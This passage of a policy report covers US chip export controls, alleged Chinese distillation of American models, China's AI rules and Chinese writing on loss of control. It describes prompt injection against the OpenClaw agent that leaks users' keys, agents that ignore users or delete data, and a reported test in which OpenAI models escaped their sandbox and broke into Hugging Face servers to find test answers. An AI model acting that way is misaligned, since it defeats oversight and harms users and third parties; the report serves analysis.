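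These decisions were hard to reconcile with the original argument for the controls, since a payment to the US Treasury does not limit what a buyer can do with a chip. Supporters of the sales, including Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, argued instead that Chinese developers who could buy Nvidia chips would stay dependent on American technology, and that Huawei would lose the customers it needed to improve its own chips.

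### Rented computing

Until November 2026, a Chinese company needed a licence to import an advanced chip but could rent time on one in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. On 16 November the bureau issued a rule to close this large gap. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers of advanced chips to get a licence if they know that the data centre receiving them, wherever it is, will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. An operator that takes on such customers after the chips arrive needs the licence itself. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

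The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at an aggregate TPP of 12 million. If that is simply the sum of the chips' ratings, it corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H200, would have come to 2.7 times this limit. But the roughly 760 such chips that the limit allows could, running continuously, supply the 2.8 million chip-hours used for V3 in about five months. The rule therefore blocks Chinese companies from renting very large clusters but leaves them enough chips in one place to train a model of V3's size slowly. The bureau counts data centres together if a network lets them share work as a single system. A customer who can divide a job among unconnected sites might stay below the limit at each one. Dividing the work this way is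 difficult for a large training run but easy for running a finished model.

The bureau exempted recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, because it sees no comparable security threat in them. This spares the core business of companies like ByteDance. The exemption is also difficult for data-centre operators to apply, since the same chips can rank videos and train a language model on the same day.

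Another part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass the chips on to China. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt if the required reports are filed. The bureau threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. It also formally removed the Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for model weights.

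The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

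A scandal at Nvidia increased the political pressure. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. The rule appeared four days later and covers Singapore, but it amends ten parts of the export regulations, so officials had probably been drafting it for some time. The scandal is more likely to affect later policy, because scrutiny from Congress would make it hard for the administration to loosen the controls again. Huang agreed to a closed-door interview with three House committees on 1 December, and Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense congressional oversight. The administration did not let the scandal disturb the summit. US officials said beforehand that Trump would not raise Nvidia with Xi, according to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation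 before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026).

### What China can make, buy and withhold

Huawei designs the leading Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips. The table uses the makers' own specifications, rounded.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes per second) | Position in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | Washington allows sales under licence; Beijing has discouraged them |
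| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Washington allows sales under licence; few orders |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8.0 | Washington forbids sales |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 3.2 | Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 | Huawei scheduled it for late 2026 |

The 910C's rated processing power is about three-quarters of the H200's. The difference is often larger in practice because developers have had much longer to adapt their software to Nvidia's chips. The 950DT has a lower TPP than the 910C, which joins two processors in one package. Huawei compensates by connecting hundreds of chips into one system, though this uses more electricity.

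Producing enough chips is a bigger problem than designing them. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older equipment to print each layer in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce because Chinese makers are only beginning to produce it. Huawei got around SMIC's limits for a while by obtaining processors from TSMC through intermediaries. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington estimated that it obtained more than two million. In response, the bureau told foreign manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves designers in certain countries fewer ways to show that a chip is not restricted.

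Huawei does not publish its output, and outside figures vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated that Huawei's 2026 production would provide about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia's. Even if the true figure were twice his estimate, China could not supply its frontier developers with chips on the American scale.

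Yet Beijing has been reluctant to let Chinese companies buy the chips that Washington allows. In the summer of 2025, the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials pressed companies to choose domestic chips. When the H200 became available, Reuters reported that Chinese customs agents had orders to block it. Beijing later permitted some purchases, but in February 2026 Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from the few H200s that Washington had licensed for China.

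Chinese developers get some of their best chips through smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. That range is too wide to establish exactly how much compute Chinese developers have, which also makes it harder for American officials to predict Chinese progress from the controls.

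China has export controls too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in magnets for cars, missiles and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of these metals, and foreign carmakers soon ran short. In October it announced much wider rules, which would have covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. The two governments then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, under which China suspended the wider rules and promised to restore supplies. The US was still pressing for those supplies nearly a year later, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

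### How one model learns from another

Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, lets a developer with few chips benefit from computation that someone else has already paid for. The developer of the stronger model, the "teacher", spent heavily to find good ways of answering hard questions. The weaker model, the "student", only has to imitate the results. With access to a teacher's answers but not its weights, the method works roughly as follows:

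1. The developer writes or generates many prompts in the areas where the student is weak, such as coding or legal reasoning.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the intermediate reasoning if the teacher reveals it.
3. It discards bad answers. Programs can run the code and check the mathematics, and another model can grade the rest.
4. It trains the student to predict each saved answer, one token at a time.

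In the last step, the training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and p is the probability that the student gives to it. The loss falls as the student finds the teacher's words more likely. If the saved answers include reasoning, the student learns the method as well as the result.

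The student model still needs broad training first, because a few hundred thousand answers are not enough to teach it a language from scratch. Developers everywhere distil their own models into smaller ones. DeepSeek did so openly with R1, using about 800,000 examples to train small versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of that competitor's terms of use.

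### The accusation of 8 September

The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation made that charge on 8 September 2026, two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (as Z.AI). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation was the core of how they develop AI.

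American developers do not offer their models in China, so the agencies say the companies went through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. The agencies also allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and that MiniMax tried to convince Anthropic's coding tool that it was a MiniMax product. They advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find and subtly degrade the answers they give to suspected copiers.

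Some of the advisory's claims conflict with known release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, but their list also includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, both too late for the period they give. The list for Moonshot includes an OpenAI model with open weights, whose licence lets anyone train on its outputs. These errors suggest that the agencies combined several sources without much checking, though they do not disprove the charge.

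The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development is also hard to test. Even 10 billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of DeepSeek V3's training data, but a small amount of good reasoning data late in training can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had traced more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek's total is much smaller than the others, but it equals about a fifth of the number of examples (800,000) that DeepSeek used to distil R1. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much the Chinese industry as a whole depends on distillation.

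Several Chinese companies probably copied American models on a large scale, which saved them time and money, but copying cannot account for all of their progress. DeepSeek developed and published the designs that made its V3 and V4 models cheap to run, and a developer cannot copy such designs from another model's answers.

Beijing rejected the charge the next day. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance" and urged Washington to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek had answered more specifically a year earlier, when *Nature* published its R1 research. The company said that R1 had not learned from OpenAI's reasoning examples, though V3's training data included web pages containing text from OpenAI's models. Bessent found the alleged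 copying reassuring, saying, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us."

His argument implies that if Chinese companies can copy an ability once an American company sells access to it, a shortage of chips will delay them less than supporters of the chip controls hope. But nobody can distil a model that its developer keeps to itself.

### Have the controls bought time for safety?

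Supporters of the chip controls argue that a lead over China gives American developers time to test their models and, if necessary, slow down. They also expect China to have more reason to bargain if it is short of chips.

The controls have clearly hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The shortage limits how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve. But Epoch AI, which puts the average gap in ability at seven months since 2023, does not find that the US lead has grown steadily. The gap might have closed without the controls, though nobody can observe what would have happened. The safest reading is that the controls have helped to preserve a lead of some months.

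A lead helps safety only if someone uses it for that purpose. An American developer that is seven months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American rival, which limits how long it can wait without falling behind. Officials have mainly defended the controls for reasons other than allowing time for caution. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, called advanced chips "the way we stay ahead in the race for superintelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (2026).

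The controls evidently give Washington bargaining power, and it has traded them several times. It suspended the ownership rule as part of a truce in which Beijing promised to restore rare-earth supplies, and it allowed sales of the H20 and H200 in return for a share of the revenue. None of these deals required China to take safety measures such as testing models, reporting incidents or restraining its developers.

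### Have they driven China away?

Chinese officials and some American critics counter that the controls show Washington wants to hold China back. In their view, this gives Beijing little reason to trust American proposals on safety and a strong reason to build its own chips. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who said that the November rule was "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries.

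Self-reliance was Chinese policy long before 2022. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made domestic production a goal of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they had lacked. Large Chinese technology companies had preferred Nvidia, and many turned to Huawei only when they could not count on getting Nvidia's chips. But Beijing's coolness towards the H20 and H200 suggests that lifting the restrictions now would not reverse this shift, so the critics have a stronger case about the past than about what Washington should do next. A ban on Nvidia's chips also creates demand for Huawei's, whereas a ban on lithography machines limits how many Huawei can sell.

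China has so far kept talking to the US despite the controls. It attended the first session of the new AI dialogue less than two weeks after the distillation accusation. The two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on rented computing, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug. However, attendance does not show how much China is willing to reveal at these meetings, and the controls may make it less open. A government that expects its rival to exploit any weakness will hesitate to describe what its best models can do or how many chips it has.

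### Can chips stay off the agenda?

Both governments have found it useful to keep these disputes separate from their dialogue on AI. In September Greer said conversations about the most advanced chips were "not really happening" in the negotiations with China. The commentator on Huxiu noticed that the distillation charge was missing too, and considered this a normal way for rivals to restrict each other while still talking. If either side had insisted on settling the chip dispute first, there would probably have been no AI dialogue.

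The arrangement depends on a small group of people treating two closely related subjects as separate. Bessent leads the AI talks, and his department helped write the November rule. China's Commerce Ministry includes the AI dialogue in its trade consultations, and it also responded to the rule. Its spokesperson said the restrictions departed from the "important consensus" between Trump and Xi and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). If Beijing retaliates, suspending the AI dialogue would be one of the options that harm China least.

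The subject matter will also make it harder to keep talks on AI risk separate from chip controls. Although two governments can exchange warnings about a dangerous model without discussing chips, they can hardly agree to limit the training of such models without discussing them, because compute is one of the few inputs that an outsider can count.

The arrangement may be tested sooner. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the deadline for data centres that serve Chinese companies is 17 February. If Washington refuses the licences, those companies could lose much of their rented computing power within weeks of the truce's expiry, when Beijing may again be free to restrict rare earths.

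## The OpenClaw warnings and how China regulates AI

Although the US government can limit the chips that Chinese developers use, only the Chinese government can decide what they must check before offering an AI service to the public in China. Chinese regulators had to respond in early 2026 when people across the country began installing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had released a few months earlier. Users connect OpenClaw to a language model, which can then open their files, use online services and install extensions. Chinese users nicknamed OpenClaw "the lobster" after its icon.

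Local governments and companies helped OpenClaw spread. Hefei and Shenzhen issued policies to support "raising lobsters" (Qi, *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent*, 2026), and the major cloud companies let customers install the agent with one click.

### Three months of warnings

MIIT gave the first warning on 5 February, when it said that some OpenClaw installations carried relatively high security risks because of default or faulty settings, according to Global Times. An account linked to the state secrets agency later urged government offices to be extremely cautious.

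CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, followed with its own warning on 10 March. It called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", as Jiang reported in *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). OpenClaw needs wide access to a computer, so an attacker who gets in can take over the whole machine. CNCERT also described prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page. An agent that reads the page may follow them and reveal the user's system keys.

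At about the same time, government agencies and state-owned companies told their staff not to install OpenClaw on their devices, according to a Reuters report cited by Futurism. On 13 March, a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned that many installations were directly exposed to the internet, as Zhao reported in *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (2026). It also warned that some installations allowed remote access without a password and that agents might ignore their users' instructions or delete data.

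The Ministry of State Security published a safety manual on 17 March. It warned of hijacked devices, stolen data and malicious plugins, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026). The ministry also said that attackers could use the agent to spread misinformation. The manual's title, "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", helped it reach a wide audience. The newsletter AI Safety in China, from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, counted more than a million views for the phrase on one social network.

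The advice then became more detailed. On 22 March CNCERT and an industry association told individuals to run OpenClaw on a separate device or in an isolated virtual machine, without administrator rights or sensitive personal data. They asked cloud companies to assess its security, as Cui reported in *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (2026). On 31 March TC260, the country's main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI safety, opened a consultation on a draft guide that covered everything from installing the agent to removing it.

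On 8 May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued a policy on AI agents in general, which Geopolitechs translated in *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026). The agencies want to distinguish decisions that only the user may make from those an agent may make with the user's permission and those it may make alone. They propose registration, testing and product recalls for agents in sensitive sectors, and mostly self-assessment for agents used in office work and entertainment. The policy also promotes the use of agents in industry, health care, courts and public administration.

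None of this created a binding rule for companies that offer OpenClaw. The restrictions at government offices and state firms applied only to their own staff, and the May policy mainly instructs officials to develop measures later. Beijing issued warnings quickly but was slow to make law, and it promoted the technology throughout, an approach Geopolitechs describes as "deploy first, govern along the way".

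The quick reaction is weaker evidence that China is prepared for unfamiliar dangers. Cybersecurity agencies routinely deal with exposed computers and malicious plugins, and they already had the databases, alert systems and technical staff to do so. Several agencies also published overlapping advice, and none was visibly in charge.

Beijing acted more forcefully on AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or lover. Rules that the CAC proposed in December 2025 took effect on 15 July 2026. They ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for users under 14, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Providers must also remind users to take a break after two hours and undergo a security assessment at launch or on reaching one million registered or 100,000 monthly users, according to a University of Cologne blog. ByteDance's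 Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen withdrew user-created agents before the deadline, as Stanciuc reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). Beijing is evidently willing to impose burdens on AI companies when the danger concerns children and social behaviour, which the CAC has long regulated.

### How a company gets a chatbot approved

The main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice that includes almost any general chatbot. A start-up in Hangzhou that wants to launch one would go through roughly these steps:

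1. **Algorithm filing.** The company tells the CAC what its algorithm does and submits its own assessment of the risks. This duty comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022.
2. **Security assessment.** The company, or a tester that it hires, checks the training data, the model's answers and its safety procedures against a national standard.
3. **Provincial review.** The company sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials also question the model themselves.
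4. **Registration.** The provincial office forwards the application to the national CAC, which can run more tests. If the CAC approves, it adds the service to a public list, and the company must display its registration number.

A company that builds an app on an approved model can use a shorter local procedure. By the end of March 2025, the CAC had registered 346 services through the full process.

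The national standard took effect in November 2025. It is formally voluntary, but a company that ignores it has little chance of approval. TC260 based it on a technical document from February 2024, which set these thresholds:

| What the company checks | Minimum amount | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | A sample from the source | No more than 5 per cent illegal or harmful material |
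| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 98 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 per cent of the data | At least 98 per cent acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5 per cent refused |

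Because of the last test, a company can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The test includes questions about subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, which the model has to discuss acceptably.

The company must update the main question bank at least once a month and cover 31 risks, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language. TC260's 2024 document required at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each other risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 20 on one risk, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 10 of them. The model could fail all 10 and still pass, because the 90 per cent threshold applies to the whole sample and those failures would lower its score by only one percentage point.

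### What the tests look for

The 31 risks fall into five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of personal rights, and inaccurate answers in uses where errors matter most. The political risks come first, but many of the 31 would concern regulators anywhere, such as leaks of private information or incitement to violence.

The China Media Project examined sample questions that a body involved in drafting the standard had helped create. In these questions, efforts to preserve Uyghur culture counted as a threat to national unity. Alex Colville, a researcher at the project, then asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models recommended none and praised government policy instead, while Alibaba's model recommended some and added official messages. A few questions are not enough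 to measure how far such training distorts a model, but the answers are the kind that would score well on the sample questions.

A chatbot can pass these tests even if it could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. In the 2024 document, TC260 told developers to pay attention to deception, self-replication and help with malware or biological weapons, but set no test questions or pass rates for these risks. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT acknowledged in November 2025 that Chinese evaluations concentrate on domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones give more attention to frontier risks. Chinese laboratories and institutes do test for dangerous capabilities, but mostly outside the approval procedure.

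### Labels and penalties

Since September 2025, approved companies have also had to put two labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. One must be visible or audible, and the other is hidden in the file's metadata and identifies the provider. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find it. If a platform finds no hidden label but detects signs of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI content.

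A user can ask for a file without the visible label after accepting responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months. This exception makes the system more practical for film-makers and advertisers, but dishonest users can also use it to get files without the visible label. Open models are a larger problem, because someone running one on their own computer can switch off both labels.

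Regulators have enforced the labelling rules against large companies. In 2026 the CAC sanctioned ByteDance's video editor Jianying and its image and video generator Jimeng AI, as Mills reported in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. The CAC's Shanghai office had already run special enforcement actions against generative AI firms in late 2025, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *China TMT*.

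The 2023 measures set no fines but refer to other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data. Where those laws don't apply, officials can issue warnings, order corrections or suspend a service. Changes to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, about $1.5 million, for the most serious failures to control illegal content or protect networks. ByteDance could easily pay that, so the threat of suspension probably matters more to it.

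### Which documents are binding?

Chinese regulators publish many documents on AI, but only some create enforceable duties. Kwan Yee Ng's *AI Policy in China* arranges them in layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The table applies this distinction to the main documents.

| Document | In effect or issued | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Binding on public services |
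| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Binding on providers, platforms and users |
| AI companion rules | July 2026 | Binding on providers |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | January 2026 | Law, but with no new duties for companies |
| Generative AI security standard | November 2025 | Voluntary in form, but used for approvals |
| Policy on AI agents | May 2026 | Directs officials |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | 2.0 in September 2025, 3.0 in September 2026 | Guidance |

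In Article 20, the new AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law, the state promises to support AI research, provide data and computing power, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring. AI Safety in China points out that the clause is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, and considers it mainly a policy signal. The higher fines elsewhere in the law affect AI companies more directly.

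The Governance Framework covers the risks in much more detail but has less legal force. TC260 divides them into flaws in AI systems, dangers from how they are used and wider effects on society. The Carnegie Endowment found that in version 2.0, TC260 added the effects on jobs and responded to the spread of open-source and reasoning models. Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

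Its practical advice covers a system's whole life cycle. It advises developers to make sure they can return to an earlier version of a model, to check outside tools for vulnerabilities before launch, and to keep logs afterwards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 such measures.

TC260 replaced version 2.0 with version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Agents had spread widely over the previous year, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) included an appendix on managing their risks and a warning about AI that improves itself. It still called innovation and development the "first priority" of AI governance.

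The framework is voluntary, but companies cannot safely ignore it. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects regulators to judge companies against it during inspections, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). TC260 also drafts national standards, so advice in the framework can later become part of an approval test. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who asked its members to anticipate frontier risks. The group's decisions on future standards will matter more to companies than the wording of the framework.

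### The general AI law

China has no general AI law. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer, and by late 2025 passing one no longer seemed urgent. Three groups of scholars have written model laws. The best-known group, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants developers to monitor and prevent catastrophic failures throughout an AI model's life.

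Zhou Hui, who leads that group, has gone further, arguing that the State Council should have legal authority to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. He concedes that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether a general law is needed. One objection is that separate rules are quicker to write and revise. The CAC took about seven months to regulate AI companions, whereas a general law would require many ministries to agree.

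Official interest increased again in 2026. The State Council's legislative plan for the year called for faster work on laws for the "healthy development" of AI, according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. On 3 November the NDRC said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for systems from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that the plans cover data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, but found no timetable.

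The NDRC's list closely resembles the State Council's earlier one, so the November statement probably confirmed existing plans. The government has not promised a single AI law in either document and could meet its aims with several narrower ones. Safety standards that apply during development would be the more important change, because the approval procedure begins only when a company wants to serve the public. Their effect would depend on whether they were mandatory.

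### Is China stricter than the United States?

China controls public chatbots more strictly than the United States does. A Chinese company needs government approval before launching one, while an American company can launch without approval, and federal testing of frontier models is voluntary. But China's controls mainly concern what a model tells the Chinese public.

California has stronger rules on catastrophic risks, at least for its largest developers. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, these developers must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and they face fines of up to $1 million. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. China's generative AI measures exclude such models. A Chinese laboratory can train a powerful model without registering it if it uses the model only for its own research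 or offers it only to customers abroad.

Beijing would need to define frontier models differently from California. California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times the compute used for DeepSeek V3. A Chinese rule with that threshold could miss efficient models with dangerous abilities.

China's rules also leave a gap for open weights. Legal scholars and industry experts, including one from DeepSeek, wrote in *Science* in 2025 that the rules focus on services and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. The full approval procedure therefore applies when DeepSeek offers a chatbot in China, but not when it publishes the model's weights. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University found that China also lacked adequate ways to assess open models and track where they spread. They proposed a permanent assessment centre and three levels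 of control, based on a model's abilities and how widely it could circulate. The United States has no general approval procedure for open weights either.

Military AI is outside the civilian approval procedure in both countries, so comparing their chatbot rules cannot show which army tests its systems more carefully.

The LessWrong post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that binding Chinese rules at least as strong as SB 53 would make Beijing's appeals for international cooperation more credible. Such rules would also give Chinese officials information to share with their American counterparts. Chinese officials can already stop a company informally by summoning its executives or delaying its next approval. But these powers are useful only if officials know about the danger, and the approval rules do not require a laboratory to report a dangerous model that it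 does not release.

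## How Chinese officials and scientists discuss loss of control

China's approval tests for chatbots hardly touch on loss of control, but Communist Party publications now discuss it openly. The bluntest warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"; Qing, 2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that in an "intelligence explosion", usually understood as AI improving itself faster and faster, AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The byline, Qing Yuan, is probably a pen name.

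### The essay and its remedies

The warning is a single sentence in a long essay about relations between states. Qing first argues that advanced agents are hard to regulate because they keep changing in ways that ordinary evaluations cannot predict. Qing then lists risks that cross borders: fake recordings of politicians, automated attacks in 2026 on water and electricity systems in several cities, and military command systems that leave less time for decisions, so that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. The list ends with loss of control, which Qing presents as the most alarming risk. Qing argues that no country can manage such risks alone.

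Most of the remaining argument is about inequality and rivalry. Citing the World Bank, Qing writes that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. Qing describes international rule-making as slow and fragmented, and says governments that agree on principles interpret them differently. Qing also accuses unnamed countries of damaging trust with export controls and exclusive clubs, and blames them for the lack of progress on military AI and joint risk assessment.

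Qing recommends that researchers develop and share tools that detect risks, trace software flaws and identify deepfakes. Governments should draw red lines for safety but leave companies room to experiment, and each country should choose how to regulate AI. Poorer countries should get computing power and training. Because the major powers distrust each other, Qing would start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief.

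Little of this addresses the danger that Qing considers most alarming. Qing does not specify where the red lines should be, who would test models against them or what should happen if a model crossed one, and does not propose slowing development. Joint work on disaster relief might build some trust, but neither government would learn from it how to recognise a model slipping out of control.

### How much weight does the essay carry?

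*Qiushi* belongs to the Party's Central Committee and regularly publishes Xi's speeches. Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, calls it "the Party's top theory journal". Officials read it partly to learn which language the leadership accepts. But an article there can carry much less weight than a policy decision, especially when no senior official has signed it.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers Qing's warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and that some Chinese readers understand the term translated as "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as "intelligence burst". The translation makes little difference, because Qing refers in the same sentence to unexpected goals and a threat to human survival.

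The editors evidently stood by the sentence. On 27 November the journal's website ran a shorter version, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), which kept the warning word for word but left out the remedies.

In September 2024 the Chinese standards committee TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which described a future AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The Carnegie Endowment found that version 2.0, published a year later, discussed catastrophic risks in more depth. Some of that discussion used "loss of control" in a different sense, to mean knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons reaching people who should not have it.

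The journal's website had also discussed loss of control four months before the essay, after an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 two of the company's models broke out of their isolated environment during a test of hacking skills, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to look for material about the test. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame for a possible AI loss of control?"), compared the models to a student who leaves an exam to search the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of AI escaping control completely at 10 to 20 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks people project their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people see the risk as real, blamed America's market-led policy for the accident and rejected giving up AI development.

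Zhong and Qing use the same sentence about building systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. Such repetition usually means the wording has been approved. The change in November was that the Party's main journal mentioned the danger to human survival alongside that wording.

### From the 2024 decision to Xi's "human control"

The formula developed over about two years. In July 2024 the Central Committee ordered the creation of an oversight system for AI safety. The order was part of a long decision on economic and political reform, and appeared in a passage on public safety, near disaster relief and the safety of food and medicines. The Economist reported that August that a study guide for Party members then advised the country to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". Neither text was mainly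 for foreigners, so both are useful evidence of what the Party tells its own officials.

At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, the Politburo Standing Committee member responsible for science, called unrestrained competition in AI a "gray rhino", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. The term means a likely danger that people neglect. He compared safety measures to the brakes that let a driver accelerate with confidence. Chinese officials typically see safety this way, as something that makes faster development possible.

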